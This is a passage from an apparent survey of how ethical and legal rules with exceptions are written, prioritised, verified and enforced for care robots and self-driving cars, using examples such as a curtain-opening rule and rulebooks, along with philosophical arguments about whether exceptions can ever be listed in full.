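Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their system on 40 simulated overtaking manoeuvres. The system checked each manoeuvre every 0.05 seconds and classed it as illegal if the car broke the law at any check. In one manoeuvre of 222 time steps, the car broke the law only at step 118, when it failed to keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle. Thirty-two drivers, including eight driving instructors, judged the manoeuvres from videos. They agreed with the system about 84% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline ones.

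The borderline cases depended on vague terms such as "safe distance", so we can learn little from the results about how to choose priorities. The choice was easy in Rule 140 because the legislators had already written "unless".

Other researchers handle justified rule-breaking differently. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a base rule against crossing a solid line, with an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle. A driver who acts within that exception has done nothing wrong. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which puts Britain's Highway Code into logic, lets simulated vehicles break a rule and then considers whether mitigating circumstances excuse them from the penalty, so an excused vehicle has still broken the rule.

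### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks the rules for cars developed at the company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a score of zero or more for how badly it violates the rule. A speed limit's score could be the time spent above the limit. No outcome is forbidden, because the car sometimes has only bad options and must choose the least bad one.

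The rulebook also ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which it scores better. To apply this to curtains, suppose an undressed user asks the robot to open them and will be dressed in five minutes:

| Option | Minutes of exposure | Minutes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Open now | 5 | 0 |
| Open once the user is dressed | 0 | 5 |
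| Leave closed for three hours | 0 | 180 |

If privacy ranks above the request, the second option is best, because it avoids the exposure of opening the curtains now and makes the user wait less than leaving them closed. The request still counts even though privacy outranks it. In a SLEEC rule with a bare `unless underDressed`, by contrast, the exception removes the duty entirely, so leaving the curtains closed for three hours is acceptable.

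An author can also leave two rules unranked. Opening now and opening after five minutes then can't be compared, but waiting three hours is still worse than waiting five minutes. Censi and colleagues leave such gaps for the manufacturer to fill in before the car drives. A third possibility is to give rules equal rank and combine their scores, for instance in a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that ordinary weighted scoring is a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank.

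One of Censi and colleagues' experiments shows that ranking liability above severity can lead to a harder crash. They made a car's planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, so that a collision seemed unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those that others caused, it stayed in its lane, even though it would hit the vehicle there at a higher speed.

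A strict ranking also lets a trivial gain on a high-ranking rule outweigh a huge loss on a lower one. A robot that ranks privacy first would leave a user in the dark all day to avoid one second of exposure. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) reduces this problem with thresholds. Each rule has a measure of risk and a threshold, and only the risk above the threshold counts as a violation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone in the street would see the undressed user for five minutes, and the threshold is one minute. The expected exposure is half a minute, which is below the threshold, so the robot opens the curtains. If the designer measures risk by the worst case instead, the exposure is four minutes over the threshold, so the robot waits.

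Writing a rulebook is easier than justifying it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules in numbered levels. Avoiding other vehicles is at level 9, while yielding to traffic with priority and limiting jerky driving are both at level 1. At least two of the rules are placeholders that a car can never violate.

A planner that looks further ahead may not need to rank the rules. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. The car can return to the right-hand lane in time if the planner considers the sign as soon as it is within sensor range, but if the planner considers it too late, the car cannot avoid breaking a rule.

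### The patient who refuses a call to the caregiver

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) studies a body sensor network that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver if the patient asks to stop the monitoring while their health risk is high. Another blocks the notification if the patient requests privacy and does not consent to involving anyone else. When both apply, preventing harm conflicts with autonomy and privacy.

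An author could add a high-risk exception to the privacy rule, or a no-consent exception to the notification rule. Either edit would remove the conflict, so a consistency check cannot show which is right. Silva Junior and colleagues use this case to explain what a situational conflict is, but do not resolve it.

In a related conflict, a patient agrees to only partial monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors, so one rule requires the tracking to continue and another forbids it. Two experts in software requirements negotiated a solution with the system's engineer, who said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

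This avoids a simple choice between the two rules, but the patient's restriction still gave way. Collecting only anonymous data can protect a patient's identity, but it doesn't amount to respecting a refusal to be tracked. No patient, doctor or lawyer took part in the session. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethics, such as safety requirements, which are non-negotiable, from "soft" ethics, in which they include privacy and autonomy. Yet they also list data-protection regulations among the sources of the patient's right to consent. Treating consent as soft gave the engineer's objection an advantage before the discussion began.

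### Can one ranking be right in every context?

Supporters of a fixed ranking value its predictability. Regulators can inspect it, and manufacturers can't quietly put comfort above safety. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and consider every other priority between groups of rules open to debate. They want public discussion and national or global regulation, rather than engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. They also expect regional differences, with local rules added to a shared base. Bhuiyan and colleagues see the need to change priorities from country to country as a weakness.

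In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) argue that priorities should depend on the situation, even within one country. An ambulance on duty may need to put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should give more weight to keeping its distance. Their 19 driving rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups.

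Chang and colleagues compared their rankings with people's preferences between possible manoeuvres in 92 traffic scenarios. A single fixed ranking matched the majority preference about 81% of the time, and separate rankings for each scenario raised this to about 86%. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context, but they appear to have scored the separate rankings on the same judgments they had used to tune them, which would favour those rankings. The fixed ranking did well considering that the typical individual agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

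In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. Under the fixed ranking, the car should swerve to keep a safe distance, but most people preferred it to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues' tuned ranking puts predictable driving above keeping a distance in this scenario. They also suggest distinguishing violations the car causes from those others cause. With that distinction, the original ranking might have given the preferred answer.

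Defenders of fixed rankings can often reply by moving the context from the ranking into the rules. For example, after a fall, a responsive user's refusal keeps the cooking robot from calling for help for one minute, so autonomy comes before safety. After a smoke alarm, safety comes first. No single order of the two values fits both cases, but a fixed order of the two rules does, because their conditions distinguish a fall from a fire that could also kill the neighbours. However, the rules must then contain every relevant difference between situations, and moral particularists doubt that anyone could list them all.

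## How does a running robot decide whether an exception applies?

Once people have settled the rules and their priorities, a robot still has to work out which exceptions currently apply. It has to use a camera, a microphone and a smart watch to infer whether a user is undressed or highly distressed, and any of these devices may give an unclear reading or none at all.

### From the request to the duty

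Suppose a calm, undressed user says "open the curtains". Following the cycle that Troquard and colleagues describe, the robot could handle the request like this:

1. It senses the situation. Speech recognition turns the sentence into the fact that the user has asked, the camera software looks for clothes, and the watch supplies signs of distress.
2. It evaluates the rule's conditions. The user has asked, is not dressed and is not highly distressed.
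3. It infers its duties, which are to keep the curtains closed and to explain why.
4. It acts. A planner turns the duties into speech or movement.

For step 3, the robot can use a solver, as the conflict checkers do. The robot's software gives the solver the facts, the translated rule and the statement that there is no duty to open the curtains. If no values satisfy all of these, the duty follows, as it does for a dressed user. For the calm, undressed user, the solver finds values that satisfy them all, so the robot has no duty to open the curtains. Troquard and colleagues also checked for spurious duties. For example, when a dressed user asks, it does not follow that the robot has a duty to keep the curtains closed.

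They also wrote the rule as an answer set program. With the names spelled out, it reads:

```
open(Y)       :- asks(X,Y), dressed(X).
open(Y)       :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), distressed(X).
keepClosed(Y) :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
explain(X,Y)  :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". X is a person, and Y is the thing the person wants opened. When Troquard and colleagues gave the program the facts that the user had asked and was highly distressed, it returned a duty to open the curtains. Their Prolog version answers queries instead of listing everything that follows. For a calm, undressed user, it printed that it was obliged not to open the curtains and could not open them while the user was undressed.

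The program in these tests already contained the facts about the user, so the tests cover step 3 but not whether a robot can sense the facts that step 3 needs.

The program needs more work before it can handle two people sharing a room. If one is dressed, the other is undressed and calm, and both ask the robot to open the curtains, the program returns a duty to open them and a duty to keep them closed. It reports no contradiction because `open` and `keepClosed` are unrelated symbols. If only the dressed person asks, the program returns a duty to open the curtains even if the roommate is undressed, because it checks only the clothes of the person who asked.

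### When a reading is missing

Suppose the user is under a blanket. The robot knows that the user has asked, but it cannot determine from its camera whether the user is dressed.

Under the classical translation, the robot ought either to open the curtains or to keep them closed and explain why, but the translation does not determine which. If the robot knew the user was distressed, that would settle the matter, because the duty to open the curtains would then hold either way.

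The answer set program always reaches a decision because it uses a closed-world reading, in which anything not known to be true counts as false. It therefore treats the user under the blanket as undressed and keeps the curtains closed. The robot also tells the user that the curtains cannot open "while you, the user, are undressed", even if the user is wearing a coat.

Now suppose the programmer had named the variable `undressed` instead:

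```
open(Y)       :- asks(X,Y), not undressed(X).
open(Y)       :- asks(X,Y), undressed(X), distressed(X).
keepClosed(Y) :- asks(X,Y), undressed(X), not distressed(X).
explain(X,Y)  :- asks(X,Y), undressed(X), not distressed(X).
```

With complete readings, this program gives the same answers as the first. Without a reading on the user's clothes, it cannot establish that the user is undressed, so it opens the curtains. The table shows the results when the robot knows about the request and only one other fact, or none:

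| Also known | Classical translation | Program with `dressed` | Program with `undressed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No particular duty | Keep closed and explain | Open |
| Highly distressed | Open | Open | Open |
| Undressed | No particular duty | Keep closed and explain | Keep closed and explain |

Naming a variable "undressed" rather than "dressed" makes no difference in classical logic, because "undressed" just means "not dressed". But a closed-world program treats anything it can't prove as false, so whoever names the variable also decides, perhaps without noticing, what the robot does when the sensor fails.

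The same goes for distress. If the programmer uses `calm` instead of `distressed`, a missing reading counts as distress, which is a reason to open the curtains. Of the four ways to combine the names for dress and distress, only `dressed` with `distressed` keeps the curtains closed if both readings fail.

Published versions of the rule differ on this point. In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard use `dressed`. Datalog, a relative of Prolog for drawing conclusions from large sets of facts, also treats missing facts as false. Mirani used Datalog again in 2025 but named the variable `underdressed`, so a missing reading would make that robot open the window. The paper doesn't discuss this. The question doesn't arise in the York definition of the SLEEC language, which assumes that the robot can always read every measure.

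A programmer can instead make ignorance a case of its own. Answer set programs have a second kind of negation, written with a minus sign, so that `-dressed(X)` means that the program has positive evidence that X is not dressed. The last line of the first program could become two:

```
explain(X,Y)  :- asks(X,Y), -dressed(X), not distressed(X).
check(X)      :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), not -dressed(X),
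                 not distressed(X).
```

The robot still keeps the curtains closed while it is unsure, but it now asks whether the user is dressed. It says the user is undressed only if it has evidence.

### When silence counts as refusal

When a robot can't tell whether an exception applies, keeping the curtains closed is usually harmless, but doing nothing after a fall can be dangerous. Calinescu and colleagues describe the first version of the cooking robot's rule about falls, which required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes unless the user did not assent. In that case, the robot was not to call for four minutes. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule banned the call when the user was most likely to need it.

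Calinescu and colleagues use this fault as an example of an over-restrictive rule. Their repair adds the measure `userResponsive`, so that a lack of assent blocks the call only if the user is responsive. The robot needs a new ability to supply this measure. For example, it could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep learning to look for a response.

The value of `userResponsive` can be missing too. Under a closed-world reading, the robot then treats the user as unresponsive and must call, which is the safer mistake. If the author had instead named the measure `userUnconscious` and written the exception as "does not assent and is not unconscious", a missing value would block the call for a minute.

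Missing information can also override a known fact. In a larger version of the curtain rule, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard add a last exception that forbids the robot to open the curtains if the user and the window are in different rooms, even if the user is highly distressed. If the robot loses track of which room the user is in, the program cannot establish that the user and the window are in the same room, so the robot refuses even a highly distressed user standing beside the window. The program groups exceptions to the left, although Troquard's earlier paper nests them to the right, so the two interpretations don't correspond neatly to different research groups.

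### Can the robot reason fast enough?

Reasoning with the classical translation can be slow in the worst case, because deciding whether a duty follows is coNP-complete. A duty doesn't follow if even one situation fits the rules and the known facts but lacks the duty. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one, or establishing that none exists, can take far longer. Problems whose counterexamples can be checked quickly form the class coNP, and coNP-complete problems are among the hardest in it.

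Troquard and colleagues prove this using a standard puzzle. The puzzle is to make many statements of the form "p or q or r" true at once, where each letter may also stand for a negation. Each statement can be written as the SLEEC rule "if not p then r, unless q". Under the translation of "unless", this rule is false only when p, q and r are all false, as is the original statement. A fast method for SLEEC rules would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. Each condition and response in these rules is a single symbol or its negation, so keeping the conditions short does not make the problem easy.

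Troquard and colleagues also identify a restriction under which the time needed grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the rules. Every condition must be a negated symbol, and every response must be a symbol without negation. The curtain rule doesn't have this form, because "the user has asked" and "the user is highly distressed" are not negated. An author could rewrite them as "not silent" and "not calm", and split the response that contains two duties. But this works only if no other rule uses one of these symbols the other way round, for instance by applying when the user is calm.

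The renaming is harmless in classical logic, but in a closed-world program it would make the robot open the curtains whenever its sensors failed. A missing report of silence would count as a request, and a missing report of calm would count as distress.

A robot that has read all its measures avoids the worst case, provided that the rules' conditions mention only sensed facts. A few missing readings do little harm, because three yes-or-no readings have only eight possible combinations, which a computer can check easily. Thirty have more than a billion, but a good solver rarely has to try them all, and a robot with that many failed sensors should probably stop moving.

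Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard separate sensed facts from duties and leave out deadlines. They tested their Datalog programs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. For the curtain rule with a million users and ten million rooms, the program took about 12 seconds. In a second test, a software agent chose a charity for its owner, and the rule gained an exception with each charity on the list. The running time depended on the number of rules and hardly at all on the number of people who had donated. The program handled up to 1,000 rules in less than 15 minutes.

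Fifteen minutes is too long for a robot that has just seen someone fall, but the rule sets that Feng and colleagues collected average about 26 rules per system. At that size, the complexity result does not prevent a robot from inferring its duties. The tests ran on a laptop rather than a robot's onboard computer and did not include sensing time. Calinescu and colleagues expect sensing to require more computing than inferring duties, because working out what is happening in a room and what a user wants takes advanced hardware and software.

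### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

The programs need a yes or no for each condition, but people can be partly dressed or somewhat distressed. An engineer can set a fixed threshold for a reading such as heart rate. Assadi and Inverardi instead use fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Their January 2026 encoding covers both exceptions to the curtain rule.

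The user gives each kind of garment a score for how much it contributes to being dressed. In the paper's example, a dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1. The robot adds up the highest score from each category, so a second pair of socks makes no difference. It then compares the total with the user's threshold, here 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers total 0.9, so the user counts as dressed, while a T-shirt and socks total only 0.5.

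This lets a user decide that a nightgown counts as dressed, which a fixed definition would not allow. But the published algorithm counts each distinct score only once, so a user who gave tops and trousers a score of 0.5 each would count as undressed while wearing both. A garment the camera fails to recognise adds nothing to the total, so poor visibility can also make a dressed user count as undressed.

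Distress takes more work, because the robot has to combine the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature:

1. Each input gets a degree of membership in three categories. A heart rate, for example, can be partly medium and partly high.
2. A table of rules assigns low, medium or high distress to each combination of categories. These levels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.
3. Each rule gets a weight equal to the lowest degree among its four inputs.
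4. The distress score is the weighted average of the rules' values. If it is above 0.6, the user counts as highly distressed.

Assadi and Inverardi class a 40-year-old's heart rate as medium from 90 to 153 beats per minute and high above 180, with a gradual change in between. Suppose for simplicity that the other three inputs each fit one category completely, and that distress is medium when the heart rate is medium and high when it is high. A heart rate of 171 is two thirds of the way from 153 to 180, so it is high to degree 2/3 and medium to degree 1/3. The score is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user who asks.

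| Heart rate | Degree of "medium" | Degree of "high" | Score | Curtains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Closed |
| 162 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.6 | Closed |
| 171 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.7 | Open |
| 180 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Open |

When only one input varies, the fuzzy logic calculation gives the same result as a fixed threshold of 162 beats per minute. It still has a sharp boundary, since the robot opens the curtains at 163 but not at 162.

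The method is more useful when several signs are slightly raised. Suppose heart rate and blood pressure are each high to degree 1/4 and medium to degree 3/4, and the table assigns high distress if either is high. Three rules for high distress then have weight 1/4 each, and one rule for medium distress has weight 3/4. The score is (3/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.5) / (3/4 + 3/4) = 0.65, which is above the cutoff. If only one were raised, the score would be 0.575. Separate thresholds for heart rate and blood pressure would miss the case where both are slightly raised, although a simple weighted sum could also catch it.

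The numbers need better support. The heart-rate limits look like exercise guidelines. The top figure, 180, is the usual estimate of a 40-year-old's maximum (220 minus age), and 90 and 153 are 50% and 85% of it. Someone in bed in great distress with a pulse of 120 would count as medium, while a fit person on a treadmill could count as high. Assadi and Inverardi report a score of 0.635 for one example and class it as high distress, but they omit the arithmetic and give only one of the table's rules in full. They did not test the method on a robot or compare its scores with people's actual distress.

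A degree of truth also differs from a degree of certainty. A user in a nightgown may be dressed to degree 0.8 even if the camera has a perfect view, while a camera may be only 80% sure that it sees a dress. Assadi and Inverardi's scores are degrees of truth, and they don't help when a reading is missing. If the watch sends no heart rate and the software gives all three heart-rate categories a degree of 0, every rule has a weight of 0 and the formula divides zero by zero, so someone still has to decide what the robot should do in that case.

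### Guardrails on the care robot

A robot may infer a duty but not follow it, because other parts of its software may have different goals. Calinescu and colleagues propose using SLEEC rules as guardrails, which monitor the cooking robot's perceptions and decisions and restrict its actions when a rule applies. The guardrails are separate from the rest of the control software, so engineers can update them when the user's consent or the emergency procedure changes, without fully retraining the robot. The proposal also includes training data that distinguishes compliant from non-compliant behaviour, for example after falls where the user has or has not given assent.

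The ALMI project built a prototype and filmed it helping with cooking and responding to a simulated fall. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrails but report no measurements of how well they work. In their description, the guardrail blocks an emergency call after a fall unless the user assents or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm going off. This omits the exception for an unresponsive user. A programmer who worked from that description instead of the repaired rule would again stop the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious.

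A guardrail that can only block actions can enforce a ban but not a duty. Calinescu and colleagues describe a faulty design in which the robot puts its current task first. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. It takes three minutes to abandon the task and calls for help two minutes later, a minute too late. The guardrail would not prevent this, because the robot does nothing forbidden while it fetches the ingredients. A verification program can find the fault in a model of the design before anyone builds the robot.

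De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, describe a system that can also make the robot act. It wraps three components around the robot's existing software:

- the Monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules use;
- the Enforcer runs the rules and works out the duties;
- the Executor turns each duty into tasks and sends them to the robot.

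In a firefighting drone, for example, the Monitor reports that the camera has started and a person is nearby, the Enforcer infers a duty to go home, and the Executor commands the drone to return.

The Enforcer reruns the rules whenever the Monitor detects a changed condition, which could help with an exception that begins after the request. For example, a user might ask the robot to open the curtains, then undress while it is crossing the room. If the robot keeps the request on record until the curtains are open, rerunning the rules would produce a duty to keep them closed. Engineers can also load revised rules while the robot is running. De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrate the process on the drone example and have published their code, but they leave trials in other settings and with different stakeholders to future work.

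### Monitors

A monitor reports a breach without intervening. Mirani's extension of FRET generates a Datalog monitor from the rules. The monitor first infers the robot's duties from the sensor data, then compares them with a record of what the robot did. For a duty to call support, the second step is:

```
violation_of_callSupport() :- callSupport(), !observed_callSupport().
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the monitor reports a violation if the robot ought to call support and the record contains no call. Missing facts count as false here too, so the monitor also reports a violation if the robot did call but the log entry was lost.

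Duties in this version take effect immediately, so a robot that needs a minute to reach the window would appear to be in breach until it got there. For a ban such as `not_open`, the general scheme looks for a record that the robot did not open the window, which few robots would log. It would be simpler to report a violation when the robot ought not to open the window and the record shows that it did.

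Mirani presents this extension as a proof of concept and gives no measurements for the monitors. The companion paper for TACAS 2026 also provides monitors only for rules without timings. According to Mirani and colleagues, SLEECinFRET supports timings but generates neither inference programs nor monitors. Someone who writes "open the curtains within 30 minutes" can therefore check the rule in SLEECinFRET before the robot runs, but cannot get a monitor for it from either version.

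A monitor also cannot detect a sensing error if it uses the same sensor data as the robot. Suppose the camera fails and the program uses Mirani's variable `underdressed`. The robot infers a duty to open the window and opens it in front of an undressed user. The monitor makes the same inference, finds the expected action in the record and reports no violation. To catch the mistake, the monitor would need a separate source of information, such as a second camera or a complaint from the user.

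## Can the exceptions to a rule ever be listed in full?

A robot can read every sensor correctly and still do the wrong thing because nobody thought of the exception that applies. The curtain rule has two exceptions, but neither covers a fire in the garden or a photographer in the street. Whoever wrote the rule could add both, but some philosophers argue that there will always be more exceptions to add.

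### The unfinished "unless"

Hart based his 1949 argument on how people learn law. A student who knows what makes a contract (two parties, an offer, an acceptance) still has to learn what can follow the word "unless", such as one party lied about the goods, the other signed under threat, or somebody was too drunk to understand. These defences have little in common. Lawyers sometimes sum them up by saying that consent must be "true, full and free", but Hart thought this phrase meant only that none of the defences applied, so someone who didn't know the defences couldn't apply the phrase.

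In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart drew the moderate conclusion that a rule ending in an unfinished "unless" is still a rule. Someone who has promised to visit a friend has a duty to go, even though nobody can list everything that would excuse them. A judge can apply such a rule because they can recognise a good excuse that is new to them, whereas a robot that follows a chain of exceptions can accept only the excuses in its program.

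The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objects to the exceptions on the list as well as to its length. His particularism starts from the claim that a reason's force can change with context. Having borrowed a book from someone is usually a reason to return it to them. But if they stole the book from a library, the borrowing is no reason at all to give it back to them. The distress exception in the curtain rule can change in the same way. Distress is a reason to open the curtains because refusing does harm. But if an undressed user believes that somebody in the street is watching and asks in panic for the curtains to be opened, the rule requires opening them even though that may make the distress worse.

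A defender of rules can answer that the exception should have said "distressed by the refusal". That wording fixes this case, but Dancy would expect the more precise reason to count differently too, in some context that nobody has described yet.

Together, these arguments imply that every finite list of exceptions fails in some situation. Any single exception can be written down and added, but the longer list then fails somewhere else. Townsend and colleagues accept this conclusion. They add that a rule containing all its exceptions would be too long to learn or use, and they quote Horty's doubt that anyone could even formulate one.

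Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950 with an example about traffic lights. A driver stops at red and goes at green, then meets a faulty light that shows both. Stopping may be safest, but that can cause another problem later. Townsend et al. and Calinescu et al. both quote Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Turing was answering people who inferred from this that humans are not machines. He accepted that no such set of rules is possible but rejected the inference, because a machine's behaviour need not come from a list of rules of conduct.

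### A fire outside

A new case makes the replies to this objection easier to judge. A calm, undressed user smells smoke and asks the robot to open the curtains so they can see what is burning. The neighbour's shed is on fire. The curtain rule requires the robot to keep the curtains closed and explain why. Most people would probably want it to open them, because seeing the danger matters more here than the user's privacy.

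The philosopher Richard Holton (2002) keeps principles by adding a premise whenever someone applies one. For the curtains, the reasoning would be:

- the user has asked for open curtains;
- the user is undressed and not highly distressed;
- that's it;
- so the robot ought to keep the curtains closed.

"That's it" means that no further fact would change the verdict. The fire is such a fact, so the third line is false and the conclusion does not follow. The principle still holds, even though nobody listed fires as an exception. But the robot cannot check the third line. A program with a closed-world reading treats whatever it cannot establish as false, so in effect it assumes that the third line is true. A robot without a fire sensor therefore accepts all four lines and keeps the curtains closed.

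Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend principles against particularism. They let a principle refer to all its defeaters at once, as in "open the curtains when asked, if nothing defeats the request". According to Townsend and colleagues, Horty disputes that this makes the principle complete. The dispute makes little difference to a robot, which cannot evaluate "nothing defeats the request" without a list or some other way to recognise a defeater.

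Pekka Väyrynen's hedged principles replace the list of exceptions with the explanation behind the rule. Being undressed is a reason for closed curtains because people outside could see in, so the reason disappears when they can't. This single hedge covers darkness, a high floor, frosted glass and a window that faces a wall. An engineer can apply the idea by using a measure such as `visibleFromOutside`, although the robot then has to estimate what a passer-by could see. The hedge does not help with the fire, because neighbours watching it can still see the user. Privacy is still a reason to keep the curtains closed, but safety outweighs it. Väyrynen's approach therefore suits exceptions that cancel a reason, but somebody still has to compare the reasons when one outweighs another.

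An engineer can reply that a care robot has few capabilities and works in one home, so it can tell only a limited number of situations apart. The curtain rule depends on two yes-or-no measures, so a team can inspect all four situations that are possible after a request. The 2024 rule set for the cooking robot has 15 measures, which make 32,768 combinations even with only two values each. That is too many to check by hand, but a solver can search them.

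However, the limit is on what the robot can distinguish, and much more than that can happen around it. With only two measures, a calm, undressed user with a burning shed outside is the same case as one without. The team can add a measure and put a new exception at the end of the chain:

`unless fireOutside then OpenCurtain within 1 minutes`

This gives the right result for the shed. But if the fire has reached the window, the robot has to pull back the only layer between the user and breaking glass. The repair needs its own exception, much as Turing's driver could expect.

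The engineer's reply is more convincing as design advice than as a claim that the list is complete. A team can remove capabilities that create more cases than it can handle, or have the robot pass unfamiliar cases to a person. The York dressing robot, for example, has a voice and video link to a support team, but the robot would still have to notice that a case was unfamiliar. Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot if no stable combination of capabilities and rules emerges, and they regard cancellation as a positive outcome.

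### How rule writers gather exceptions

Townsend and colleagues do not try to list every exception. They offer a procedure for finding enough of them, which users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers work through together. The curtain rule grows like this:

| Stage | What the team does | The curtain rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the principles that matter in this setting | No rule yet, only autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm |
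| 2 | Matches the principles to the robot's capabilities | Open the curtains when the user says so |
| 3 | Looks for harm that the rule could do | Unchanged, but it could expose the user |
| 4 | Weighs the conflicting principles and writes an exception | … unless the user is undressed |
| 5 | Rates the effects of the new rule and checks it again | … unless the user is highly distressed |

A principle such as autonomy is too abstract for a robot to act on, so in stage 2 the team chooses concrete proxies for it. The proxies for autonomy are the user's instructions and assent, which the robot can receive through voice recognition. The team then asks how each capability could affect each principle. For instance, a camera used as a motion sensor raises more privacy concerns than an infrared sensor.

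In stage 5, the team marks how each exception affects the principles. The exception for undressed users gets a plus for privacy and for explaining the decision, but a minus for autonomy and psychological health. The harm to psychological health leads to the second exception, for highly distressed users, which gets a plus for autonomy and psychological health and a minus for privacy.

A minus therefore remains, and the team could refine the rule again. Townsend and colleagues stop because they consider the loss of privacy a justifiable trade-off. In general, they expect a team to stop when it is reasonably obvious that further refinement would add nothing relevant, and they acknowledge that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater. Calinescu and colleagues still list this as an open problem in 2026 and call for formal stopping criteria.

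The procedure might miss the fire. The dressing robot cannot detect fires, so matching principles to its capabilities gives nobody a reason to mention one. Somebody has to think of it in stage 3, and the team can then ask for a new sensor. The procedure still depends on people's imagination, though it gives them several occasions to use it.

The cooking robot acquired its measures in a similar way. Researchers chose its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Thinking about principles then led them to add measures for whether the user is busy and whether the user assents to an emergency call. The measure for whether a fallen user is responsive came later, from comparing the rules with the robot's purpose.

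Silva Junior and colleagues put the search for exceptions into a form. For each task, the team fills in fields such as the condition that should hold at the end and an event that would obstruct the task. A program then turns the form into SLEEC rules. The obstacle field is a useful prompt, because it makes an engineer who describes "open the curtains" consider what should prevent it. But one of the published templates has a fault. With a shorter name for the final condition, it reads:

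```
when PursuingTask and done then AchievedTask
     unless not done then ReportFailureTask
```

This rule applies only if the task is done, but its exception requires that the task is not done. The exception therefore never applies, and this rule never makes the robot report a failure.

### What stakeholders changed in a car's rules

The stakeholders who corrected the self-driving car's rules in Toronto's Normative Requirements Repository made these changes:

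| Correction | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules added | 20 |
| Rules refined | 5 |
| Duplicate rules deleted | 1 |
| Events added | 1 |
| Measures added | 0 |
| "Unless" clauses added | 0 |

The original rules contain 20 "unless" clauses, so the stakeholders knew how to use them. In the corrections they put the circumstances into the triggers instead, as in `when CarDriving and (not peopleConsentObtained) then not RecordPeople`. More importantly, the corrections add no new measures and only recombine circumstances that the car could already detect. All 20 added rules respond to concerns that the stakeholders had already written down, so the analysis showed them where their rules did not fully address those concerns.

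The corrected list still omits some of the car's own events. According to a comment in the file, the twelve bans on filming people without consent should cover every event involving the car. Their triggers include driving, slowing down and changing lanes, but not stopping or parking. The bans have no time limit, so in the trace semantics each one applies only at the moment of its trigger. A car could therefore start filming pedestrians as it stops for them, provided none of the twelve trigger events happens at the same time.

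The rules also have a gap for Turing's faulty traffic light, which shows red and green at once. Red and green are separate measures, so both can be true, and one rule then requires the car to stop while another requires it to drive. A checker that treats stopping and driving as unrelated events reports no conflict. The car would do better if its software classed the light as unrecognisable, because another rule would then make it slow down.

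Three of the original 20 exceptions can never apply. The rule for red lights, for example, applies only if the light is red, and its exception is that the light is not red. According to a comment in the file, "unless" stands in for "until". But the SLEEC language checks an exception only once, when the trigger occurs, so the exception has no effect when the light changes.

### Can a language model find the missing exceptions?

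Developers train large language models on text about a huge range of everyday situations, so such a model might suggest exceptions that a small team overlooks. The Toronto and York researchers first used one for a different purpose. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, they describe how they looked for connections between the events and measures that a team had already named:

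1. They gave ChatGPT the grammar of the language, the list of terms, and a definition and example of each kind of relation.
2. The model proposed relations, for example that two events cannot happen together or that one measure implies another. It had to give a justification before each verdict.
3. A program removed relations that contradicted one another.
4. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted or rejected the rest.
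5. The researchers ran the checker again with the accepted relations.

In one example, the robot's battery is low, and one rule requires it to mute its notifications while another requires it to send the user a warning. The checker finds no conflict until someone adds the relation that a muted robot cannot deliver a warning. This relation came from the model's output.

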